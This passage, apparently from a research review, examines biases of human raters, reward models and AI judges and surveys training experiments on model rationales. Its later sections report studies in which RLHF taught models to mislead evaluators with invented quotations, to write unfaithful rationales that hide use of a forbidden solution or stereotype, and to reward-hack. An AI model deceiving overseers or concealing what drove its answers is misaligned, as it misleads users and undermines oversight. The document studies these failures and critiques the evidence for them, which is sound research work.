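where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Four citations of four different papers have a diversity of 2, and four citations of the same paper have a diversity of 0.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a response's lead in diversity raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in the number of citations lowered its chance by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations, but they did not hold diversity constant. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the response has already cited, so they add little but clutter.

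The same pattern appeared in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, with effects of 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. The judges, who had or were working towards doctorates, also penalised responses whose in-text citations did not match their reference lists (−10.1 points), so they must have read the citations with some care. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results can't show whether experts penalise irrelevant citations.

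In their analysis of the SciArena votes, length had no significant effect once they controlled for other factors, including how much of a response's content was missing from its rival. This unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. The researchers who voted may therefore have been rewarding longer responses for saying more. But in the much smaller ResearchQA sample, length had a large effect and unique content had no significant effect.

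### What people say they value and what they reward

People can easily say whether they care about citations, but they may not know how much they reward length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated how important it was to them that a response had attributes such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

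Chen, Zheng and Zhu devised a measure that a program can compute from the text for each of seven attributes in the survey. They measured relevance by the similarity in meaning between the answer and the user's message, and factuality by the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. They also measured five features the survey had not mentioned: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They compared only answers to the same message, and controlled for which model had written each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

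Length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in relevance was associated with a score 3.7 points higher, in lists and headings with one 1.9 points higher, and in refusals with one 2.1 points lower. Cautious wording had almost no association. Model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. This rose to 22.6% with the seven measures of what people said they valued, to 23.1% with the five features that nobody had been asked about, and to 25.6% with both sets.

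Counting figures and capital letters is a poor way to measure whether an answer is factual, and nobody checked the facts, so these results do not show that people care more about length than about truth. Chen and colleagues also tried a measure based on how other participants had perceived each model. On this measure, people who gave an attribute a relatively high priority did give higher scores to models that others perceived as strong on it. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and only 7% asked for shorter ones. Much of the reward for length in this dataset may therefore reflect a wish for more detail.

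After each conversation, participants rated how "factual and informative" their favourite answer had been. Of the twelve features, length was most strongly associated with these ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.16 after controlling for the type of conversation and the length of the user's message). Longer answers may have been more informative. But if people take length as a sign that an answer is factual, telling raters to judge accuracy will not stop them from rewarding length.

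People's stated reasons would not reveal the problem either. The reasons participants gave for choosing their favourite answer were closely related to how they perceived it (a coefficient of 0.55) and hardly related to its length (0.03). Someone who likes a long answer because it seems thorough will say it was informative. Similarly, few of Pacer and Lombrozo's participants mentioned simplicity when they explained their choices.

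Features of this kind also help predict choices in other records. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used HH-RLHF, an older set of comparisons from Anthropic, and gave reward models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, along with the text. The measures raised the models' score for separating chosen from rejected responses from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on such records can therefore predict choices better by relying on these features, whatever led people to make them.

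### Rewriting responses one feature at a time

In ordinary preference records, responses that differ in length, jargon or formatting also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs that differ mainly in that feature. To test jargon, for example, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response in technical language, and then rewrite the result in plain language. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any unrequested changes introduced by rewriting could affect both versions.

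One of their examples is an answer about the benefits of exercise. The plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical version makes roughly the same claim using phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The vague version of a similar answer says that exercise supports health and enhances well-being. The specific version says that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

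They used two measures. The *skew* of a reward model is the share of pairs in which it gives the exaggerated version the higher score:

skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ,

where N is the number of pairs and mᵢ is 1 if the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher in pair i and 0 otherwise. The *miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with people:

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|,

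where hᵢ is 1 if most of three human judges prefer the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise.

A reward model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration. If people and a reward model each choose the exaggerated version in five pairs out of ten, but never in the same pair, their skews are equal and the miscalibration is 100%. With flattery, for example, the four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs.

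The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority chose the exaggerated version of the other four features. The last column gives the reward models' figures after a repair that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together.

| Feature exaggerated | Reward models | People | Reward models after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | about 23% |
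| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | 38.5% |
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | about as often | not targeted |

Reward models were far more favourable to vagueness and jargon than people were. They were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing the technical version slightly less than half the time, while people clearly disliked it. They preferred the vague version, which people tended to reject. Reward models also strongly preferred lists, but people shared that preference.

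The disagreement about jargon is larger than the skews alone suggest. If a reward model chose the technical version in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, and there were no connection between the two sets of choices, they would disagree in

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. The actual figure was above 50%. So the reward models' scores seem to have contained little or no information about which technical answers people would accept. About 100 pairs are too few to rule out a weak connection.

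People favor longer responses on Search Arena and in PRISM, but here they chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The instruction was to lengthen the response and change nothing else, so the extra words added little. People apparently like longer responses that say more and dislike padding. The reward models, however, chose the padded version 60% of the time.

Jargon shows the same contrast between natural and rewritten responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data on which all four reward models had been trained. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. The corresponding share for structured responses was 65.5%. Technical terms in natural responses often accompany real knowledge, which may be why those responses are chosen. A reward model that learns from these records not to penalize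 jargon will also fail to penalize it when the knowledge is missing.

The contrast between the versions was sometimes extreme. The plain version had to use language that a non-expert could easily understand, while the technical version was for specialists. The human judges were crowdworkers, and specialists might have chosen the technical version more often. For vagueness, the questions were about research on language technology, and the judges were three of the researchers themselves, who knew the subject but also knew what they were testing.

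### Repairing the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data. Suppose annotators preferred response A to response B, and neither contains jargon. GPT-4o rewrites B in jargon, and the researchers add a comparison in which A beats the rewritten B. They assume that jargon would not have made B better than A, so no one has to judge the new pair. They created 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

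Treating each feature separately reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Nearly all of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). Miscalibration for length changed by only −3.4 points (95% confidence interval −17.8 to 11.0). It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did.

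The repair seems to have reduced how often the reward models accept jargon more than it improved their ability to tell when jargon is acceptable. In the version that targeted three features together, the skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23% and miscalibration fell by 15.1 points. The lower skew alone would have reduced miscalibration by about 14 points if the reward models' choices had been unrelated to people's choices both before and after the repair. The change is an improvement for someone who wants fewer needlessly technical answers, but a reward model that has learned to penalize every technical term will also penalize those that an accurate explanation needs.

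Similarly, if researchers tried to discourage false purposes by adding purposes only to rejected rationales, the reward model could learn to penalize all purposes, including true ones. They would also need comparisons in which a rationale that cites a true purpose is preferred to one that omits it.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) correct a reward model without retraining it. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of numbers that represent the response internally. For a feature such as length or confidence, the method finds the direction in which these numbers change as the feature increases, and reduces the weight that the score gives to that direction. For a new set of responses, it selects the features to correct by measuring how strongly the scores depend on each one, which doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

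One of their tests used Arena votes in which style favored the response that people had rejected. Before any correction, five reward models agreed with people on between 20% and 51% of these pairs, with an average of 33%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so for most of the models style outweighed whatever had led people to their choice. Correcting several features at once raised the average by 18 points, to about 51%, with individual models ranging from 40% to 70%. Liu and colleagues selected the pairs for this conflict, so the figures don't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

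### AI judges

When a language model judges, its preferences may come from its own training rather than from a record of human choices. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models. All four rewarded diverse citations more strongly than the human researchers who had judged them. The effect was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points for the models and 1.8 for the researchers. The models differed on the number of citations. The effect was −12.8 points for Skywork-Critic, which its developers had trained specifically as a judge, and was not significant for two of the others.

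The judges could not open the cited papers. To test how they used citations, Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference list of one response in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made every judge less likely to choose the response, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Each judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though future years are impossible. Swapping the web addresses so that each title linked to a different paper had a smaller effect, of 2 to 4 points. The judges seem to respond to whether a reference looks right, but these results are weak evidence that they can tell whether it supports the response's claims.

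AI judges also agree with experts less than experts agree with one another. On 2,000 of the SciArena comparisons, OpenAI's o3, the best AI judge Zhao and colleagues tested, picked the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time. When a second researcher with a similar background judged a sample of the comparisons, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

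Most tests of AI judges start from a list of suspected biases, but *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A "teacher" model rewrites incorrect answers to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The judge compares them with correct answers and explains its choices. The teacher then reads the judge's explanations for its wrong choices and proposes further biases that might account for them. To test a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, to exploit it. The method keeps the bias if the judge then makes more errors.

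This process produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models. Adding one of these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Stronger models had fewer biases, with 48 for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 and 19 for the largest. Errors rose most on mathematics questions, by 11.1 points, even though the judges had originally done best on them.

These counts probably overstate the number of separate biases. The method keeps any proposed bias that increases errors, so some will have passed by luck. Length may also explain more of the increase than Lai and colleagues allow. In a test on RewardBench, one judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% when the wrong answers had the biases, but was only 27.9% after the researchers cut those answers to roughly their original length. They take the remaining 3 points as evidence that length is not the whole explanation.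 The result could equally suggest that length explains most of the increase, although cutting an answer short also makes it easier to reject.

They also assembled 1,178 of the hardest cases into a new test, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time and another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, only 20.4%. The test includes only cases that a different judge got wrong twice, so these error rates are not typical. But the difference between the two models shows that an AI judge can resist this kind of rewriting.

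### Single causes and purposes

Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether reward models or language models prefer explanations with a single cause, or explanations that cite a purpose. The closest tests of AI judges are by Lai and colleagues, who list a "simplification bias" and a "complexity bias" among their results. Neither label refers specifically to the number of causes. Finding both in the same search is also little evidence of whether a judge prefers simplicity or complexity overall, because the method looks only for rewrites that cause errors.

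Earlier work used simplicity to evaluate models' explanations but didn't test whether models favour simpler ones. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a program that scores causal explanations partly on parsimony, which it measures by counting reasoning steps and new concepts. The program picked the right answer more often than GPT-3.5 did as a judge, by 17.5% on average, so parsimony, together with the program's other criteria, can help to identify a correct explanation.

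The length of an explanation is a poor measure of how many causes it names. *Explainable agency* (2024), in its discussion of when people prefer simple explanations, describes a study that measured simplicity separately by number of causal mechanisms, length and language. An explanation can be simple by one of these measures and not by another. The false account of the aeroplane wing has one cause even if it fills a page, and "he was tired and the road was icy" gives two causes in eight words. Padding made responses in the rewriting experiment longer without necessarily adding a cause, and reward models still chose them.

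Longer answers often list more causes, as they did on the Reddit forum, where both length and the number of causes went with higher ratings. A reward model that favours length will therefore tend to favour answers that list several contributing causes, which is one of the predicted changes. For rival diagnoses, training is predicted to favour a single cause, but a preference for length would work against this because two diseases usually take longer to describe than one. If training on such a reward model did not increase single-cause diagnoses, the preference for a single cause might be absent or the preference for length might be hiding it, and only a comparison of answers of equal length could show which.

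A reward model's tolerance of jargon doesn't show how it would score irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as a needless sentence about the frontal lobes. The rewriting experiment expressed roughly the same claims in harder words, while the neuroscience experiments added a new claim, often in ordinary words. People also rejected the jargon, whereas the neuroscience impressed many non-experts. Irrelevant citations are a closer match to the neuroscience detail, because they also look like evidence but support nothing, and people on Search Arena rewarded them.

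Vagueness is somewhat relevant to the preference for few unchecked predictions, because vague claims are hard to prove false. But the vague responses in the rewriting experiment also touched on more topics than the specific ones, so the reward models might have favoured them for their apparent breadth.

An explanation's length, jargon and vagueness don't show whether it appeals to purpose. The false sentence "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" and the true statement that oxygen is a by-product of making sugar are both short, plain and specific. A reward model with no preference about those features could still score the false sentence higher.

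Researchers could test reward models directly, mostly with materials that psychologists have already written. They could give a reward model the case of Treda, the alien with two symptoms, and state how many aliens have each disease. The model would score two diagnoses of equal length, one naming a single disease and the other a pair, and researchers would make the pair more common until the scores matched. Lombrozo's participants reached this point when the pair was about four times as probable as the single disease, so a reward model that had learned their preference should reach it at about the same ratio. To test whether a model favors explanations that cite a purpose, researchers would need true purposes as well as false ones, because a high score for a false one could also result from poor knowledge of biology.

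The existing records would allow an easier test, though only a correlational one. About a third of the questions in SciArena ask for an explanation of a concept. Researchers could have a language model count the causes and purposes in each answer, much as Miroyan and colleagues had one classify citations, and add these counts to the Bradley-Terry model along with answer length. Repeating the analysis with a reward model's scores for the same answers would show whether it gives causes and purposes more weight than the voters did.

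## Training experiments on model explanations

A reward model's biases matter only if training passes them on to the language model. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's answers and rationales before and after training.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In their reading task, a model was given a question about a long passage, chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote a rationale for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. In the programming task, a second model wrote Python programs to solve problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

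Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human judgments of whether answers and rationales were correct, and the other from about 39,000 comparisons on Arena. The programming model had no reward model and instead received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people check a program with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people matched one another (0.63).

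Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

The table shows how their judgments changed. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

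| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of correctness | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the experiment as evidence that human feedback can lead a model to sophistry. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

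Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain them either.

As the theory predicts, training removed the errors that people could see. Rationales for wrong answers became more coherent. Before training, one rationale started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, the model argued consistently for its choice and supported it with quotations it had invented or taken out of context. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but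 only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

### What the reward model could not check

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading task. Both reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's response, but not the passage, so they could respond to how plausible a rationale sounded but could not check it against the text. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and found it insufficient for 86 to 88% of the examples.

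This put a low ceiling on accuracy. A model that answered correctly whenever the text allowed it, and guessed on the other 87% of questions, would be right

0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

of the time. The original model was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of its answers. It had little accuracy to gain, but it could still make its rationales more convincing.

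Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. This is partly right, since reading 3,700 words takes most people about 15 minutes and the evaluators had three. But an evaluator with the passage can at least look up a quotation, which the reward models couldn't do because they didn't have the passage. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper never mentions the missing passages and presents its setup as ordinary RLHF.

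They then repeated the experiment with the Arena type of reward model and gave the full passage to both models. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process such long texts. They also had the language model write its rationale before its answer, and their prompt for the reward model marked which quotations appeared word for word in the passage. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. The reward rose with it, so there was no sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without doing better at the task.

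In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the rationale-first format but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing passages therefore explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly. The summary of the critique attributes the hacking entirely to them, but the older model or the order of answer and rationale must also have contributed.

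This conclusion also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count only runs in which reward rises while accuracy falls. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises may still be learning to write more convincing rationales for its guesses, which would be close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The critique is also limited because it repeated only one of the three settings, used a different base model, and had no people judge the results. Nobody has measured how convincing the 72%-accurate model's rationales are on the 28% of questions it gets wrong. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the rise in false acceptance on that task is the best remaining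 evidence from the original study, though it concerns programs rather than explanations.

In the reading task, training can reward accuracy only if the judge has the passage. Suppose two rationales each include a line attributed to the passage, but one line is invented. A reward model without the passage can score only how the lines read, and more training data would not fix that. The model being trained also needs the passage, because otherwise it can't find the true rationale even if the judge would reward it.

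AI judges can accept a wrong answer even when they have enough information to reject it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that handle both images and text. Attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the judges 12.7 percentage points less likely to reject it. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. The judges even accepted some answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36 to 39% of these answers when a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% when the explanation offered no support. The judges evidently had enough information to reject these answers, since they had already done so with confidence.

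### Rewarding a hidden shortcut

The passage would let a judge check whether a rationale is accurate about the world. To check whether the rationale is faithful, the judge needs to know what produced the answer. Ferreira and colleagues studied how training works when the judge lacks this information, and then gave it to the judge.

Their Math Book task gives a model an algebra problem and a solution that the prompt forbids it to use. In their second task, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, and the prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. One such sentence is about a client who has heard a good review of a toolmaker's service. The researchers again measured reliance on the forbidden information by running each task without it. For BiasQA, they replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

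The first experiment used best-of-N selection. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the larger of two reward models. The last column gives the results with a remedy, explained below, that provides the reward model with information about what caused the answer.

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers, solution available | 75.2% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
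| Math Book: correct answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% | – |
| Math Book: rationales that admit using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession given | 56.7% | 72.4% | 57.5% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% | – |
| BiasQA: rationales that admit using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% | 29.0% |

On Math Book, accuracy rose by 18.4 points while admissions became slightly rarer. Accuracy rose by even more, 22.2 points, when there was no solution to copy, so the reward model was mostly selecting better algebra rather than hidden copying. The benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The fall in admissions amounts to about three of the 254 test problems, which is within the variation between runs. Selection therefore did little to make concealment worse here, but it did not reduce it either. In a smaller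 model with 3 billion parameters, the benefit of having the solution grew from 11.8 points to 17.5.

BiasQA gives clearer evidence of harm. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers by 15.7 points when the profession was given and by only 2.4 when it was not. The reward model therefore favoured responses that used the stereotype, even though the prompt forbade it. Admissions rose by only 7 points. The figures for admissions are rough, because the labels from the language model that identified them matched the researchers' own for only 79% of BiasQA responses.

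Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if it didn't admit using the forbidden information and was correct, or stereotyped in BiasQA, only when that information was available. The count rose steadily as N grew. However, they compared the best of several responses to the original prompt with a randomly chosen response to the altered prompt, so the count would have risen on Math Book even if selection had only improved the algebra.

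The comparison is fairer for DPO, where the trained model produced both responses in the same way. On Math Book, the share of unfaithful responses rose from 24.8% to 25.7% with one reward model and 27.2% with the other. The rise was larger, from 27.2% to about 34%, with the majority answer from 16 samples. On BiasQA, the share rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the larger reward model but fell slightly, to 13.2%, with the smaller one. DPO also raised the rate of admissions on Math Book from 1.6% to just over 4%, but the benefit of the solution grew by more. The results fit the theory that a reward model can encourage unfaithful rationales, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the reward model.

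### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

The remedy used the second run to test each response. If the model gave the correct answer with the solution available and a wrong one without it, the researchers added a sentence to the end of the response, before scoring, stating that the model had used the solution. The reward model already penalised such statements, so it now penalised responses that relied on the solution without saying so.

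With best-of-16 selection, the remedy lowered accuracy on Math Book from 93.6% to 87.5%. The target was 78.6%, the accuracy without any solution to copy, so the remedy closed 41% of the gap. On BiasQA it closed 71%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information about causes rather than from the presence of a confession.

A simpler version adds the sentence whenever the two answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It closed only 9% of the gap on Math Book and 32% on BiasQA. Both versions are noisy, because a model may fail a hard problem on the second run by chance. Both therefore wrongly add the confession to some honest solutions, and part of the fall in accuracy may come from rejecting good solutions.

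The remedy barely changed the share of selected rationales that disclosed using the forbidden information on either task, as the table shows, but it led the reward model to choose more responses that had not depended on that information. When the researchers used the remedy to prepare pairs for DPO, the share of unfaithful BiasQA responses fell from 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3% with the larger reward model, and disclosure usually became more common too. On Math Book, the simpler version of the remedy didn't help with that reward model, and the more informed version lowered the unfaithful share only from 27.2% to 23.6%.

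To use this method, developers have to know which part of the prompt might be misleading the model and be able to remove it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model look for protected information and rewrite the prompt without it. That could work for known problems, such as stereotypes about professions, but would miss a shortcut nobody had thought of.

### When an honest rationale looks worse

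In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, an honest rationale had to disclose a rule violation. When the researchers removed the rule from the prompt, the reward model scored correct responses highly whether or not they mentioned the solution. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that honesty can lower a response's score even when there is no rule to break.

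The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and kept the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. One question was which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is the Mississippian culture, but the hint points to the Hohokam. In a faithful response, the model reasons that Mississippian seems to fit best and then defers to the professor. In an unfaithful one, it states that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor. In this example, the faithful response scored 0 and the unfaithful one scored 9.

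Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how well each response followed the user's instructions. They compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, and left out ties. The unfaithful response scored higher in 63% of pairs from Google's Gemini reasoning model and 71% of pairs from Alibaba's Qwen. Some hints came with an instruction not to let them influence the answer, which could justify a low score for a response that admits it was influenced. But GPT-4o still strongly preferred unfaithful responses when the hint was the one about the professor, which had no such instruction.

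Length probably doesn't explain the preference. In pairs of different length, the shorter response was unfaithful 69 to 82% of the time, depending on the model, so a judge that favoured longer responses would usually have chosen the faithful one. Developers who penalise length to save computation could therefore encourage unfaithful rationales by accident.

A faithful response in this experiment also looks worse because it argues for one answer and then gives another. Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected answers for the same kind of inconsistency, and were often right to. A judge who sees only the response can't easily tell an honest account of a bad decision from a muddled argument.

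GPT-4o with a short prompt is only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use, and Chua and Evans call this evidence indirect. They wanted to explain why reasoning models mention the influence of hints more often than older models do. DeepSeek R1, whose training mainly rewarded correct answers, mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model, but the two models differ in many ways besides the reward. A Llama model trained to imitate R1's responses mentioned the professor 48% of the time, up from almost never, so a model can also learn to do this from examples.

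Studies that follow a model through training have found mixed results. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The preferred responses in that training were the correct ones, so a model can become less candid about its errors even when raters' poor judgement isn't the cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through several training stages, including DPO and then training with rewards for verifiable answers. Over these stages, the models' rationales became more useful for predicting how they would answer other questions. This is evidence against the simple claim that preference training makes rationales less faithful. But each stage also used different data, and the researchers note that other model families might behave differently.

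### Rewarding the rationale or only the answer

If judges reward convincing rationales, developers could reward only correct answers instead. Wen and colleagues tried this in an additional experiment on the same two tasks, with people judging 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate increased much less than with the original rewards. In the reading task, the rationales were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was better justified. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this comparison, so nobody knows how the missing text affected it.

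Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to persuade, but provides little incentive to improve rationales. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on questions about images and found that this reward raised accuracy but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning. That share ended at 47.4%, compared with 52.3% when the researchers also scored each rationale separately and 54.7% when they ranked the rationales of correct responses against one another.

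*RightDiff* (2026) found a sharper decline in models that judge other models' responses and give reasons for their verdicts. The researchers compared these reasons with those that human judges had agreed on.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Human reasons that the model also gave | Verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
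| Then rewarding only the verdict | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarding the verdict plus the reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |

A reward that multiplies the two parts, so that a correct verdict earns little without the right reasons, did even better on all three measures. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same decline and the same benefit from rewarding reasons in examples from its own judging models. But agreement with people's stated reasons is an imperfect target, since the reasons people gave in PRISM hardly reflected how much they favored longer responses.

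The number of possible answers may explain much of this. Suppose that half of a model's rationales are unsound, that sound ones always lead to the correct answer and that unsound ones lead to a random answer. On a question with two options, unsound rationales reach the correct answer half the time, so they make up

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 1/3

of the responses that earn the reward. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, they make up only about one in 1,000. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, and gives this explanation. The pattern was different when models had to judge which of two responses was better. Rewarding only the answer is thus safest where a lucky guess is unlikely, and many questions that call for an explanation have a yes-or-no answer.

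Rationales can improve without being rewarded directly. *SpeechCritic* (2026) trained a model to compare recordings of speech and rewarded only its verdicts, yet the model began to cite more specific and accurate evidence from the audio, possibly because each training update changes the rationale and the verdict together. Some of the wrong verdicts still came with fluent, detailed rationales.

### Problems with rewarding rationales

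A model can often earn a reward for its rationale without reasoning better, so adding one is not a reliable fix. *Why2Speak* (2026) based a reward on how much a model's decisions changed when the researchers disturbed its reasoning. This reward improved faithfulness no more than a reward for accuracy did, probably because the decisions depended much more on whether there was any reasoning text than on what it said. A model could therefore raise its reward by relying more on the format. Results also varied more between repeated runs of the same training than between the two kinds of reward, which is a reason to be cautious about any of these experiments that used a single run.

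The reward in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) depended on the model's confidence after writing a rationale. That confidence hardly varied between rationales, so the reward did little to distinguish them, and the researchers could not establish any advantage over rewarding sampled answers.

Two rewards can also interfere with each other. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), weighting the correctness and faithfulness rewards equally seemed to make them cancel out, and the trained model often did worse than the untrained one on both measures. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that when models that handle images were rewarded only for their answers, their reasoning often became less likely to be sound and consistent. When the researchers gave credit only if the answer was correct and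 the reasoning supported it, the models converged on shortcuts.

Requiring a model to write solutions that are easy to check can also reduce its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a model trained only to solve arithmetic word problems reached 57.0% accuracy, while one trained to produce solutions that a second model could verify reached 22.3%. When one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution to make it easier to check, accuracy was 56.9%. The researchers did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. This arrangement suits a reader who wants to check the mathematics, but the reader no longer sees the text that produced the answer. The rewritten solution may be correct and still reveal little about how the first model worked.

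Some attempts have succeeded, including the rewards that Yu and colleagues added and training first on a small set of expert solutions. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) rewarded models directly for disclosing what had influenced their answers, and disclosure rose substantially. Success seems to depend less on whether developers reward the rationale than on whether a model can earn the reward with a bad rationale.

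### Which predictions these experiments bear on

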